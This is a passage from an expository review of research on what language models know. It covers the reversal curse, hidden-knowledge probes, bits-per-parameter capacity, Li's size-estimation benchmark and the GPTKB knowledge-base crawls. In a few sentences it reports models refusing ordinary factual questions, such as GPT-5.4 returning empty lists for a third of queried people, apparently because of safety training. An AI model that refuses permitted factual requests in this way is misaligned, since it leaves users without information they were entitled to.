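An earlier experiment suggests another explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six open models on invented celebrities like Berglund's. After reading facts with the name first, the models scored below 4% at producing a name from a description, but 65–78% at picking it from four options. After reading facts with the description first, they scored 85–94% at producing the name, but did no better than chance at picking it from a list. When Lin and colleagues had four of the models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models nearly always started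 from a name. They seem to have tried to recall what each person on the list had done, which works only for facts learned with the name first.

The same could be happening in WikiProfile. A model asked which band Paterson helped to form can choose from Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. It could recall the bassist of each band, going from band to bassist as the article does. Multiple choice would then turn one reverse question into four direct ones, and a correct answer would not show that the model had learned the association in both directions.

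Work on repairing the reversal curse also gives some reason to doubt that a model stores a fact once and can recall it in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model restore them. These methods improve reverse answers, but only if the model has to predict, during training, the entity that the reverse question asks for. The internal representations looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction, than a single shared one. Still, models that read from left to right can partly overcome the curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model from almost zero to 50% on reversal tasks by changing its training data.

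### Knowledge in the hidden states

Another way to look for unrecalled facts is to read the model's hidden states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured knowledge by how well a scoring method S ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For a question q, they formed every pair of a correct answer a and a wrong answer b and calculated

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (total number of pairs).

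A K of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. Their external scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states to recognise correct answers to other questions. If the internal K is higher than the best external K, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

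"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The internal score was on average 40% higher than the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "Volvo" a probability of about 1% and "BMW" 76%, probably because BMW has an engine called the B58. But the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so asking the same question again does not help in those cases.

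Whether a model "knows" an answer it never gives is partly a matter of definition, but the result is hard to explain if the fact is missing. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers also raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list wherever the model had not produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, give reason for caution about such probes. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then altered the statements with typos, unusual word order, negation or translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the words less probable:

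perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens. On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false almost perfectly. As perplexity rose, the separation got worse for every model family and dataset they tested. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline was not just a matter of using an old probe on new material. It also appeared when they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly.

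This limits what the results of *Inside-Out* can show, but doesn't refute the paper. Gekhman and colleagues defined knowledge over all wordings of a question, but to save computation they tested only one wording of each question. Their probe may therefore have detected facts that the model represents clearly only when the question has familiar wording. That would fit WikiProfile's finding that models reproduce facts best in the context where they probably learned them.

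The hidden states still seem to contain more information than the output. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of judging claims without looking anything up, on nine datasets that included obscure facts and several languages. Methods that used internal states generally did better than those based on output probabilities. However, the study tested whether a model could judge a given claim, which is easier than producing the fact.

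### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking obviously helps with questions that take several steps, but it is less clear why it should help a model remember a single fact, such as when someone joined a hall of fame. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models with their thinking switched on and off. One test was SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, about 90% of which need only one step. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of them correctly without thinking and 27.9% with it. The benefit was no larger on the questions labelled as complex.

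Part of the benefit of thinking came from having more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, most of the way to the result with the original thinking. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the improvement did not come only from switching on the thinking mode. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens did not help further.

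The content of the thinking mattered too, especially when the model had many attempts at each question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. These facts worked better than filler of the same length, an effect they call factual priming. For example, without thinking, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given filler.

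Thinking may help with reverse questions in a similar way, since a model can write down candidates and then check each in the direction it learned. In WikiProfile, thinking cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

The recalled facts can also be wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the model's thinking were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. This is partly because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Choosing only attempts with true facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, though the researchers needed a web search to check the facts.

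Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned before answering. The Gemma models had no such training and only followed an instruction to reason step by step. Doing so made them more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. Thinking may mostly have widened the range of their guesses.

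Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to recall facts. The model reasoned before answering TriviaQA questions and was rewarded only for correct final answers. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and on Natural Questions from 30.7% to 34.9%. Its reasoning did not look consistently better after training, and often the model just reached the correct answer sooner.

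In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) made recalled knowledge easier to inspect by training models to write it as triples. A model received a question and up to ten related triples, none containing the answer, and added triples of its own. A second model, which stayed fixed during training, then tried to answer the question, and the first model was rewarded if the second succeeded. After further training to answer by itself, Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.5% on TriviaQA, against 51.2% for the original model with reasoning. On PopQA, which also has single-step questions, the score rose only from 17.8% to 21.2%. The models always had some retrieved triples to work from, so these scores do not measure recall alone.

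Current models score much higher than T5 did on older closed-book tests. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, GPT-5.2 scored 91.5% on TriviaQA and 58.1% on Natural Questions when told to think step by step, under a slightly more lenient rule than exact matching. But better recall only helps if the model has stored the fact. On SimpleQA, the harder set from which SimpleQA Verified comes, Ma and Hewitt's training raised GPT-OSS-20B's score only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The model may never have stored most of those facts, although question scores alone can't establish this.

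## How many facts can a model hold, and which does it miss?

GPT-OSS-20B may do badly on SimpleQA because a model of its size can't store so many obscure facts, or because its training text rarely mentioned them. Some researchers study these limits by training small models on invented facts and calculating how much the models store. Others test finished models on increasingly obscure real facts.

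### Counting facts in bits

Facts differ in how much information they contain, so researchers measure them in bits. Answering a yes-or-no question takes one bit if both answers are equally likely, and picking one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. Bojie Li gives the example of an institution's founding year in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, there are 526 possibilities, so storing the year takes about 9 bits.

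Specifying a possibility with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a model needs fewer bits for facts it can partly guess. A model that has learned that most football clubs were founded after 1850 needs fewer than 9 bits to store a typical club's founding year. It still has to store whatever it can't guess, however well it reasons.

### Two bits per parameter

Nobody knows exactly how many facts a web crawl contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented the facts themselves. They generated up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and pronoun. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, each person carries

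log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

A program turned these details into short biographies, choosing at random among 50 sentence templates for each one. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on nothing else, then measured how surprised each model still was by the correct details. If L is that remaining surprise in bits, added up over the tokens that state the facts, the model has stored

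47.6 − L

bits about the person. Ordinary words such as "was born on" don't count. A model that is certain of every detail scores the full 47.6, and one that has narrowed the employer to two equally likely companies loses one bit. Allen-Zhu and Li also added a few bits for knowing which names exist, then divided the total by the number of parameters.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models at every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to about 1. Every statement of a fact counts as an exposure, whatever its wording, so a single pass through the web could expose a model thousands of times to the fact that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States.

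The models could use most of the facts they stored. After further training on questions about half the people, they could answer questions about the other half, with a noticeable loss only in models near capacity. This depended on varied wording in the biographies. When each person had a single fixed biography, models stored nearly as many bits but could retrieve almost none of them to answer questions.

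Other text in the training data can drastically reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts "junk", biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared less than once on average. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, the models stored about one-twentieth as much of the useful material as they had without junk. Repetitive junk about only 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a marker in front of each useful biography, like the domain name wikipedia.org on a web page, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had no advance information about what the marker meant.

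Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 barely reduced capacity, while storing it in 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li describe 2 bits per parameter as a fairly universal rule. The evidence is good for small models trained on very regular data, but they did not test the rule on models as large as commercial ones.

### Why another study found 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate the capacity of similar models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704. They calculated how far a trained model could compress the strings and counted the saving as memorised information. As the number of strings grew,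 each model's total levelled off at a maximum.

The two studies measured different things, although Li describes the 3.6-bit figure as a refinement of the 2-bit estimate. The 3.6-bit figure comes from random strings, which have no grammar or other patterns to generalise from, so a model can use its whole capacity to memorise them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences and connect each detail with a name, but the 2-bit estimate includes only the names and details. The 3.6-bit figure is therefore closer to a limit on raw storage, and the 2-bit estimate is the better guide to how many facts a model can hold.

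Even the raw limit is a poor guide to what models learn from real text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text instead, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorised less about each passage and learned more general patterns.

### Would Wikidata fit?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for about 1.6 billion founding years, or for the details of about 290 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. The two researchers believe this capacity also exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that these texts contain at most 20.5 billion words, but the number of bits of knowledge in those words is a guess.

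Wikidata has about 1.62 billion statements, so 14 billion bits would allow 8.6 bits for each, slightly less than a founding year needs. Many statements need more. A full birth date took 16 bits in the invented biographies, and Wikidata holds long catalogue numbers that no model could predict. Still, by this estimate, a model several times larger might have room for all of Wikidata.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, estimated that memorising Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 epochs, or passes through the data. That is about 140 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model has.

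Part of the gap comes from how Wikidata's facts are counted. Lu and colleagues give Wikidata's size as 15 billion triples, about nine times its number of statements. Their figure is probably the size of Wikidata's database export, which splits a single statement into several triples and adds others for labels and references.

Training time explains another part. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. Lu and colleagues' models memorised almost nothing accurately with fewer than 35 epochs and kept improving until about 1,000. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) also says that longer training might have produced a better result.

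These two differences leave a factor of about eight unexplained. Part of it may be because the average triple needs more than 8.6 bits. Lu and colleagues also used a stricter test, defining a model's capacity as the largest set of facts of which it reproduces at least 95% exactly. A model that has narrowed a founding year to two candidates has stored 8 of the year's 9 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li's method, but it will still give the wrong year about half the time.

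Models also save little space on facts that imply each other. Lu and colleagues trained a model on a table of real companies, both to name a company's legal representative and to name the company given the representative. Learning both directions for the same companies took about as much capacity as learning each direction for different companies. This fits the evidence from the reversal curse that a model stores the two directions separately. Models did save space on closely related details about one company, such as its type and the code for that type.

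The largest model that Lu and colleagues trained had 0.5 billion parameters, so their estimate for Wikidata extrapolates a linear trend to a model about 2,000 times larger. It is better evidence that exact recall takes many parameters than of how large a model would have to be to memorize Wikidata.

### Testing finished models on obscure facts

Li used what a model knows to estimate how big it is. His benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. About 40% come from Wikidata, a quarter are about computer scientists, and most of the rest come from GPT-5. Li sorted the questions using six "landmark" models of increasing strength, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third landmark answers it and the second doesn't. The last tier contains questions that none of the six could answer.

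Li averaged the scores from the seven tiers and fitted a line to the results of 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant.

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. This trend accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). The fit is close partly because Li sorted the questions by which sizes of model could answer them. But scores on SimpleQA, whose questions he did not choose, also followed size closely across the ten open models with published scores (R² = 0.90).

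Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide their MLP layers into "experts" and use only a few for each token. Among the 41 such models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number active for each token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in a controlled setting, where models with 32 experts used under 9% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter.

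Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reanalysed the first version of Li's study and thought this comparison overstated the difference. The active parameter counts fell within a narrow range, which by itself lowers R². When they compared errors in predicting a model's size, active parameters did only about 13% worse.

Newer models did not know significantly more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, the gain was about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn the finding in several ways, such as comparing models only within the same family, but it held each time. However, Li scores a refusal the same as a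 wrong answer, which could hide a small gain in knowledge if newer models refuse more often.

The method gives only a rough estimate of a closed model's size. Li's 90% prediction band extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters has a range of about 0.3 to 3.2 trillion. The band doesn't include uncertainty about how to score the answers. In the first version, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the text, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions. The revised estimate is 4.7 trillion.

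Refusals also distort the estimates. The estimate is 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 and 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

### How often the training text mentions a fact

Li's results also suggest that models are likely to miss facts that few documents state, even when the subject is famous. Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the year 47%. For subjects with articles in five or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Fame therefore helps much more with the name than with the year. Founding years of towns were especially hard, probably because they tend to appear only in the history section of an article, while other documents mention the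 town for its weather or its football club.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored every reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. They could not see the training text, so they used the number of scholarly works on a topic, S, as a stand-in for how often the text mentions it. With P for the model's parameters in billions, their best fit for 16 models was

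quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores for the most and least common topics:

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

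The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. According to the formula, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic.

The formula fits modestly, accounting for 60% of the variation. Size alone accounts for 42 percentage points, and topic frequency adds 18. Models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23 because their developers trained them differently. The number of works is also an imperfect stand-in for topic frequency, since a topic with more papers has more separate references to remember as well as more mentions of the well-known ones. Because the study is observational, it can't establish that frequency causes better recall. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments are stronger evidence for that because they controlled the number of exposures.

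Among the references that models got right, larger models named less-cited papers. The median paper recalled by Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

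### Why encoding can still look nearly complete

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts in WikiProfile, even though models miss many other facts. Most of this difference comes from which facts were tested. English Wikipedia would fill less than 1% of a trillion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter, if Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of how much it contains is right. Its facts probably also appear many times in the training data, since developers value Wikipedia as training text and other websites repeat it.

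Calderon and colleagues also discarded more than half of their 5,000 candidate facts, often because a model with web search marked a question as unclear or found several answers. This filtering made the questions fairer but may have favoured facts that are easy to find online. Li, by contrast, looked for facts that large models would miss.

Scores on Li's third tier rise from near zero for models under 1 billion parameters to as much as 97% for the largest open ones, similar to the steep rise in WikiProfile encoding with size among the Gemma models. As models grow, their scores on a test of moderately obscure facts approach the maximum, but their average over seven tiers keeps rising because they can still improve on the harder tiers. On the last tier, the best models answer only 22–28% of questions correctly, and Li thinks some of those answers are lucky guesses.

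WikiProfile's encoding tests supply the text around a fact, but the tests by Li and by Smith and colleagues do not, so some of the misses in those two must be failures of recall. Li's comparison of 30 models with thinking on and off gives a hint of how many. Thinking raised scores by 2.3 points on average, mostly in the third and fourth tiers, but did not raise them in the seventh, which holds the most obscure facts. If models had stored those facts and merely failed to recall them, thinking should have recovered some, so the models probably lack most of them. The evidence is weak, though, because thinking also made some models refuse more often. A better test would give models the text that originally surrounded the seventh-tier facts and check whether they could complete it.

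## What does a model's knowledge look like when no schema is imposed on it?

Every benchmark described so far starts from a list of triples in a knowledge base, facts in Wikipedia articles or questions that people wrote. A model's score measures how much of that list it knows, but not what else it knows. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this availability bias, a term from psychology for judging by the examples that come most easily to mind. They found that GPT-4o-mini produced many statements about art periods and people's hobbies, which existing knowledge bases don't cover, so a benchmark built from those knowledge bases would leave them out.

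The alternative is to ask the model for facts without specifying which ones, then ask about everything that appears in its answers. Researchers call this crawling, after the way search engines explore the web by following links.

### From one entity to millions

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, crawled GPT-3's knowledge, starting from 140 entities. For each entity, GPT-3 first listed relations that might apply and then gave the objects for each relation. GPT-3 also reworded each relation in several ways, and the researchers kept an object only if at least two wordings produced it. To encourage the model to answer "Don't know" when it lacked a fact, they found facts it got wrong and put them in the prompt with that answer.

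Between 82% and 92% of the resulting triples were correct. Some used relations that Wikidata lacks, such as the number of championships the Boston Celtics have won, even though all the example relations in the prompt came from Wikidata.

Asking about every relation separately takes too many requests for a large crawl. Hu and colleagues' method, GPTKB, asks for everything about an entity at once:

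1. Choose one entity as the seed. They chose Vannevar Bush, the American engineer whose 1945 essay anticipated hyperlinks.
2. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about the entity, as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It requires at least one "instance of" triple, which gives the entity's type, and asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
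3. Have the model separate the objects that are named entities, such as people and organisations, from dates, numbers and phrases.
4. Add each new named entity to a queue and repeat from step 2.
5. After the crawl, merge relations that seem to mean the same thing, and do the same for types, which are also called classes.

The first request returned triples about Bush, such as his affiliation with MIT and his birthplace, Everett, Massachusetts. Both are named entities, so Hu and colleagues then asked the model for facts about each. Alan Turing appeared at the second hop and Kyoto at the third. By the tenth hop, they had asked about 5.8 million entities and received facts for half of them.

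Since nobody had told the model which relations to use, it produced 788,000 different names for them, including "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA". A program turned each name into a vector and compared it with all the more frequent names. It merged a relation r into the most similar of these if their similarity was above

threshold(r) = 1.4 × log f(r) / log f_max, kept between 0.75 and 0.95,

where f(r) is how often r occurs and f_max is how often the most common relation occurs. "Instance of" occurs about 3 million times, so a relation used fewer than about 3,000 times needed a similarity of only 0.75, while one used more than 25,000 times needed 0.95. This left 567,000 relations.

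### The three versions

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with a stronger model, GPT-4.1. For version 2.0, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to supply the facts and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to recognise and match entities.

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 1.5 (2025) | Version 2.0 (August 2026) |
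|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Relation names before merging | 788,000 | 936,000 | Merged during the crawl |
| Relations after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 207,600 |
| Classes after merging | 4,715 | 32,000 | 66,500 |
| Triples an automatic judge marked true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
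| Cost of using the models | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

The first two versions identify an entity only by its name, so they confuse entities that share a name. Version 2.0 gives every entity an identifier and a one-sentence description. Suppose the model lists "Munich" among the notable works of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names, and the model compares them with the new triple. If the only Munich so far is a German city, the model finds no match and describes a new entity, the 2005 film. It then compares this description with those of other entities that have exactly the same name. This check matters for names like "Faculty of Law", which 309 entities share. The later prompt for facts about the film includes its description.

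This process reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. When Hu and colleagues used names alone, 365 entities were listed as members of the Eurozone. Version 2.0 lists 30, more than the actual 21, partly because it sometimes treats a country and its government as separate members.

All three versions contain far more relations than any benchmark has tested; KAMEL, for comparison, had 234. In version 1, "historical significance" appears in 342,000 triples, "art style" in 84,000 and "hobbies" in 24,000, and Hu and colleagues found no equivalent in Wikidata for any of the three. Of 1,000 entities sampled from version 2.0, 36.8% were also missing from Wikidata, though human checkers could verify about nine in ten of the missing ones on the web.

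A crawl can also reveal a model's knowledge cutoff. Version 1 has 549 triples that give 2023 as a year and only 75 that give 2024, which matches GPT-4o-mini's stated cutoff in 2023. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) dates GPT-4.1's cutoff more precisely, from the number of deaths the model listed for each month of 2024. That number fell below 20 from June, and OpenAI gives the cutoff as 1 June.

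### How much of it is true?

Ghosh and colleagues audited version 1.5 by sampling 100 triples from each layer of the crawl (the entities first reached at a given number of hops). A Llama model compared each triple with the top five results of a web search. It labelled 75% of them true overall, well below GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that a high benchmark score is a poor guide to the accuracy of a model's open-ended output.

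Accuracy did not clearly fall in the deeper layers of the crawl, although fewer of the entities in those layers were in Wikidata. This can be reconciled with the evidence that models have learned less about obscure subjects, because in a crawl the model selects which facts to output and can output just a few when it has learned little about the subject. A question about the year a town was founded, by contrast, requires one particular fact. In version 1, which used a weaker model, quality did fall with depth.

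The audit also can't show how much the model left out. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) measured this by running the GPTKB prompt on 20 models for 500 subjects and comparing the answers with facts from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject. GPT-5.4 had the best balance of accuracy and coverage. The sources supported 67.1% of its triples, which covered 26.4% of the facts in the sources. No model covered more than 35%.

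A model may have learned many of the facts it leaves out. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, more than in any other category, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to discuss individuals. Models also supply facts about entities that don't exist. GPT-5.4 did so for 22 of 100 such entities and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

To see what kinds of error version 1.5 contains, Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not verify by hand:

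- 32 had the wrong object, usually something related to the right one. For example, one gave William McKinley, who represented a different Ohio district in the 19th century, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th.
- 9 had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent.
- 9 had a dubious relation, probably because of the merging step. One triple gave a code from the film database IMDb as the "method" of a television series.

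### One-sided marriages and duplicate rivers

Marriage is mutual, so a knowledge base with a schema can have a rule that infers (B, spouse, A) from (A, spouse, B). GPTKB has no such rule. In version 1.5, only 16% of spouse statements appear in both directions. Even for "sibling", the most complete of the common symmetric relations, the figure is 23%.

A missing statement could mean that the model had listed other facts about the second person. To check, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages stated in only one direction and asked GPT-4.1 whom the second person had married. It gave the right name 9% of the time, no name 13% of the time and a wrong name in the remaining cases. They conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, but the test doesn't quite show this. GPT-4.1 may understand that marriage is mutual and still fail to recall whom an obscure person married,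 as the reversal curse would predict. Some of the original statements may also have been false, which would leave no right answer. Version 1, for example, lists an invented wife for the cartoonist Jorge Cham.

Merging made some relations look symmetric when they aren't. The program treated "founder" and "founder of" as one relation, so a company could appear as the founder of the person who founded it.

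Duplicates are another problem. Version 1 has five entries for the river Elbe, under names such as "River Elbe" and "The Elbe River". Three give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Ghosh and colleagues estimated that at least 2% of the entities in version 1.5 are duplicates, based on triples such as "also known as". The real share is probably much higher, because the model doesn't always list an entity's other names. In version 2.0, matching removed nearly a third of the names.

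Nothing ensures that an object is of the right type either. Some "children" triples name a child and others give a number. Over 4,000 family triples relate a fictional character to a real person, or the reverse. For instance, the Alexander Hamilton of the musical has a wife whom the model later described as the historical Eliza Hamilton.

### Why does version 2.0 score so much higher?

In version 2.0, a human check of 200 triples found 94.5% true. The rise from version 1.5's 75% could come from a better model, from better separation of entities or from a change in judging. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, a second paper on the same version, report a revealing test in which they hid the descriptions of the subjects from the automatic judge. The share it marked true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%. The table puts this beside the other results:

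| Triples from | Judge | Saw descriptions? | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5 | Person | No | 75% |
| Version 1.5 | Llama, with a fixed web search | No | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.1, in a trial before the crawl | Person | No | 83.5% |
| Version 2.0 | Llama, with a fixed web search | No | 79.9% |
| Version 2.0 | Model that wrote its own searches | No | 80.0% |
| Version 2.0 | Model that wrote its own searches | Yes | 92.8% |
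| Version 2.0 | Person | Yes | 94.5% |

With similar automatic judging and no descriptions, the improvement is only about 4 points, from 75.5% to 79.9%. Human judges without descriptions found a bigger rise, from 75% to 83.5%, but the 75% comes from just 100 triples, so chance could explain much of that rise. Most of the remaining improvement appears only when the judge can read the descriptions.

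Part of that is a real benefit of separating entities. To check a statement about "John Martin", a judge must know which John Martin it concerns, and the description identifies him. However, the model wrote the descriptions itself, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions could bias the judge in its favour. The human figure is also a little uncertain, because the human judge was one of the researchers, and when a second researcher checked half the sample, the share marked true was 90%.

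The choice of judge had an even larger effect on the share of triples marked false. Without descriptions, Llama 4 Scout with a fixed search marked 19.9% of version 2.0's triples false, while two stronger models that wrote their own searches marked under 2% false. The apparent drop from 19.5% false in version 1.5 to 0.5% in version 2.0 is therefore mostly due to differences in judging.

No one has published a test that runs GPT-4.1 through the new procedure or measures GPT-5.1's accuracy in the old one, so the effect of the model is unclear. The choice of model clearly mattered with earlier models. In crawls of about 20,000 entities with the same procedure, 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples were true, compared with 78% of GPT-4o's.

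### Does a crawl end, and does it give the same result twice?

Hu and colleagues stopped version 1 after ten layers, and version 1.5 stopped there too, so the totals for both versions depend on that cutoff as well as on how much the models know. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested smaller crawls on ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German companies.

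All 30 standard runs with GPT-4.1-mini ended on their own. The Babylon runs took about three hours and produced 1,670 entities on average. Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS-120B also finished, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model called Teuken were still running after 96 hours. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities, including invented Wikidata identifiers, and Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king.

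Crawls of GPT-4.1-mini itself failed to finish in three of ten languages. The Italian crawl went from "government of Elam" to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" and kept producing variants without end. One such topic is enough to keep an unrestricted crawl running forever, so the fact that narrow crawls finish doesn't prove that a general one would.

Giordano and Razniewski compared the entity names A and B from two runs by their overlap,

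|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of names in both runs divided by the number in either. For Babylon it averaged 0.33. This means that each run contained about half of the other's names, since two runs of 1,500 names with 750 in common have 2,250 between them. With near-identical meanings included, 58% of entities had a match. The overlap was 0.51 for the most popular entities and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata, so a single crawl is a much better record of a model's core knowledge than of its long tail. Changing the seed or adding randomness to the model's answers made almost no difference, which suggests that little depended on the choice of Vannevar Bush.

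### How much of the structure comes from the method?

The models produced relations that no designer had listed, but the method also shaped the results. The prompt mentions the numbers 10 and 50, and in version 1, 860,000 entities have 10 triples each, 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to one of those numbers. The prompt also requires a type for every entity, so the presence of types shows only that the model can supply them when asked.

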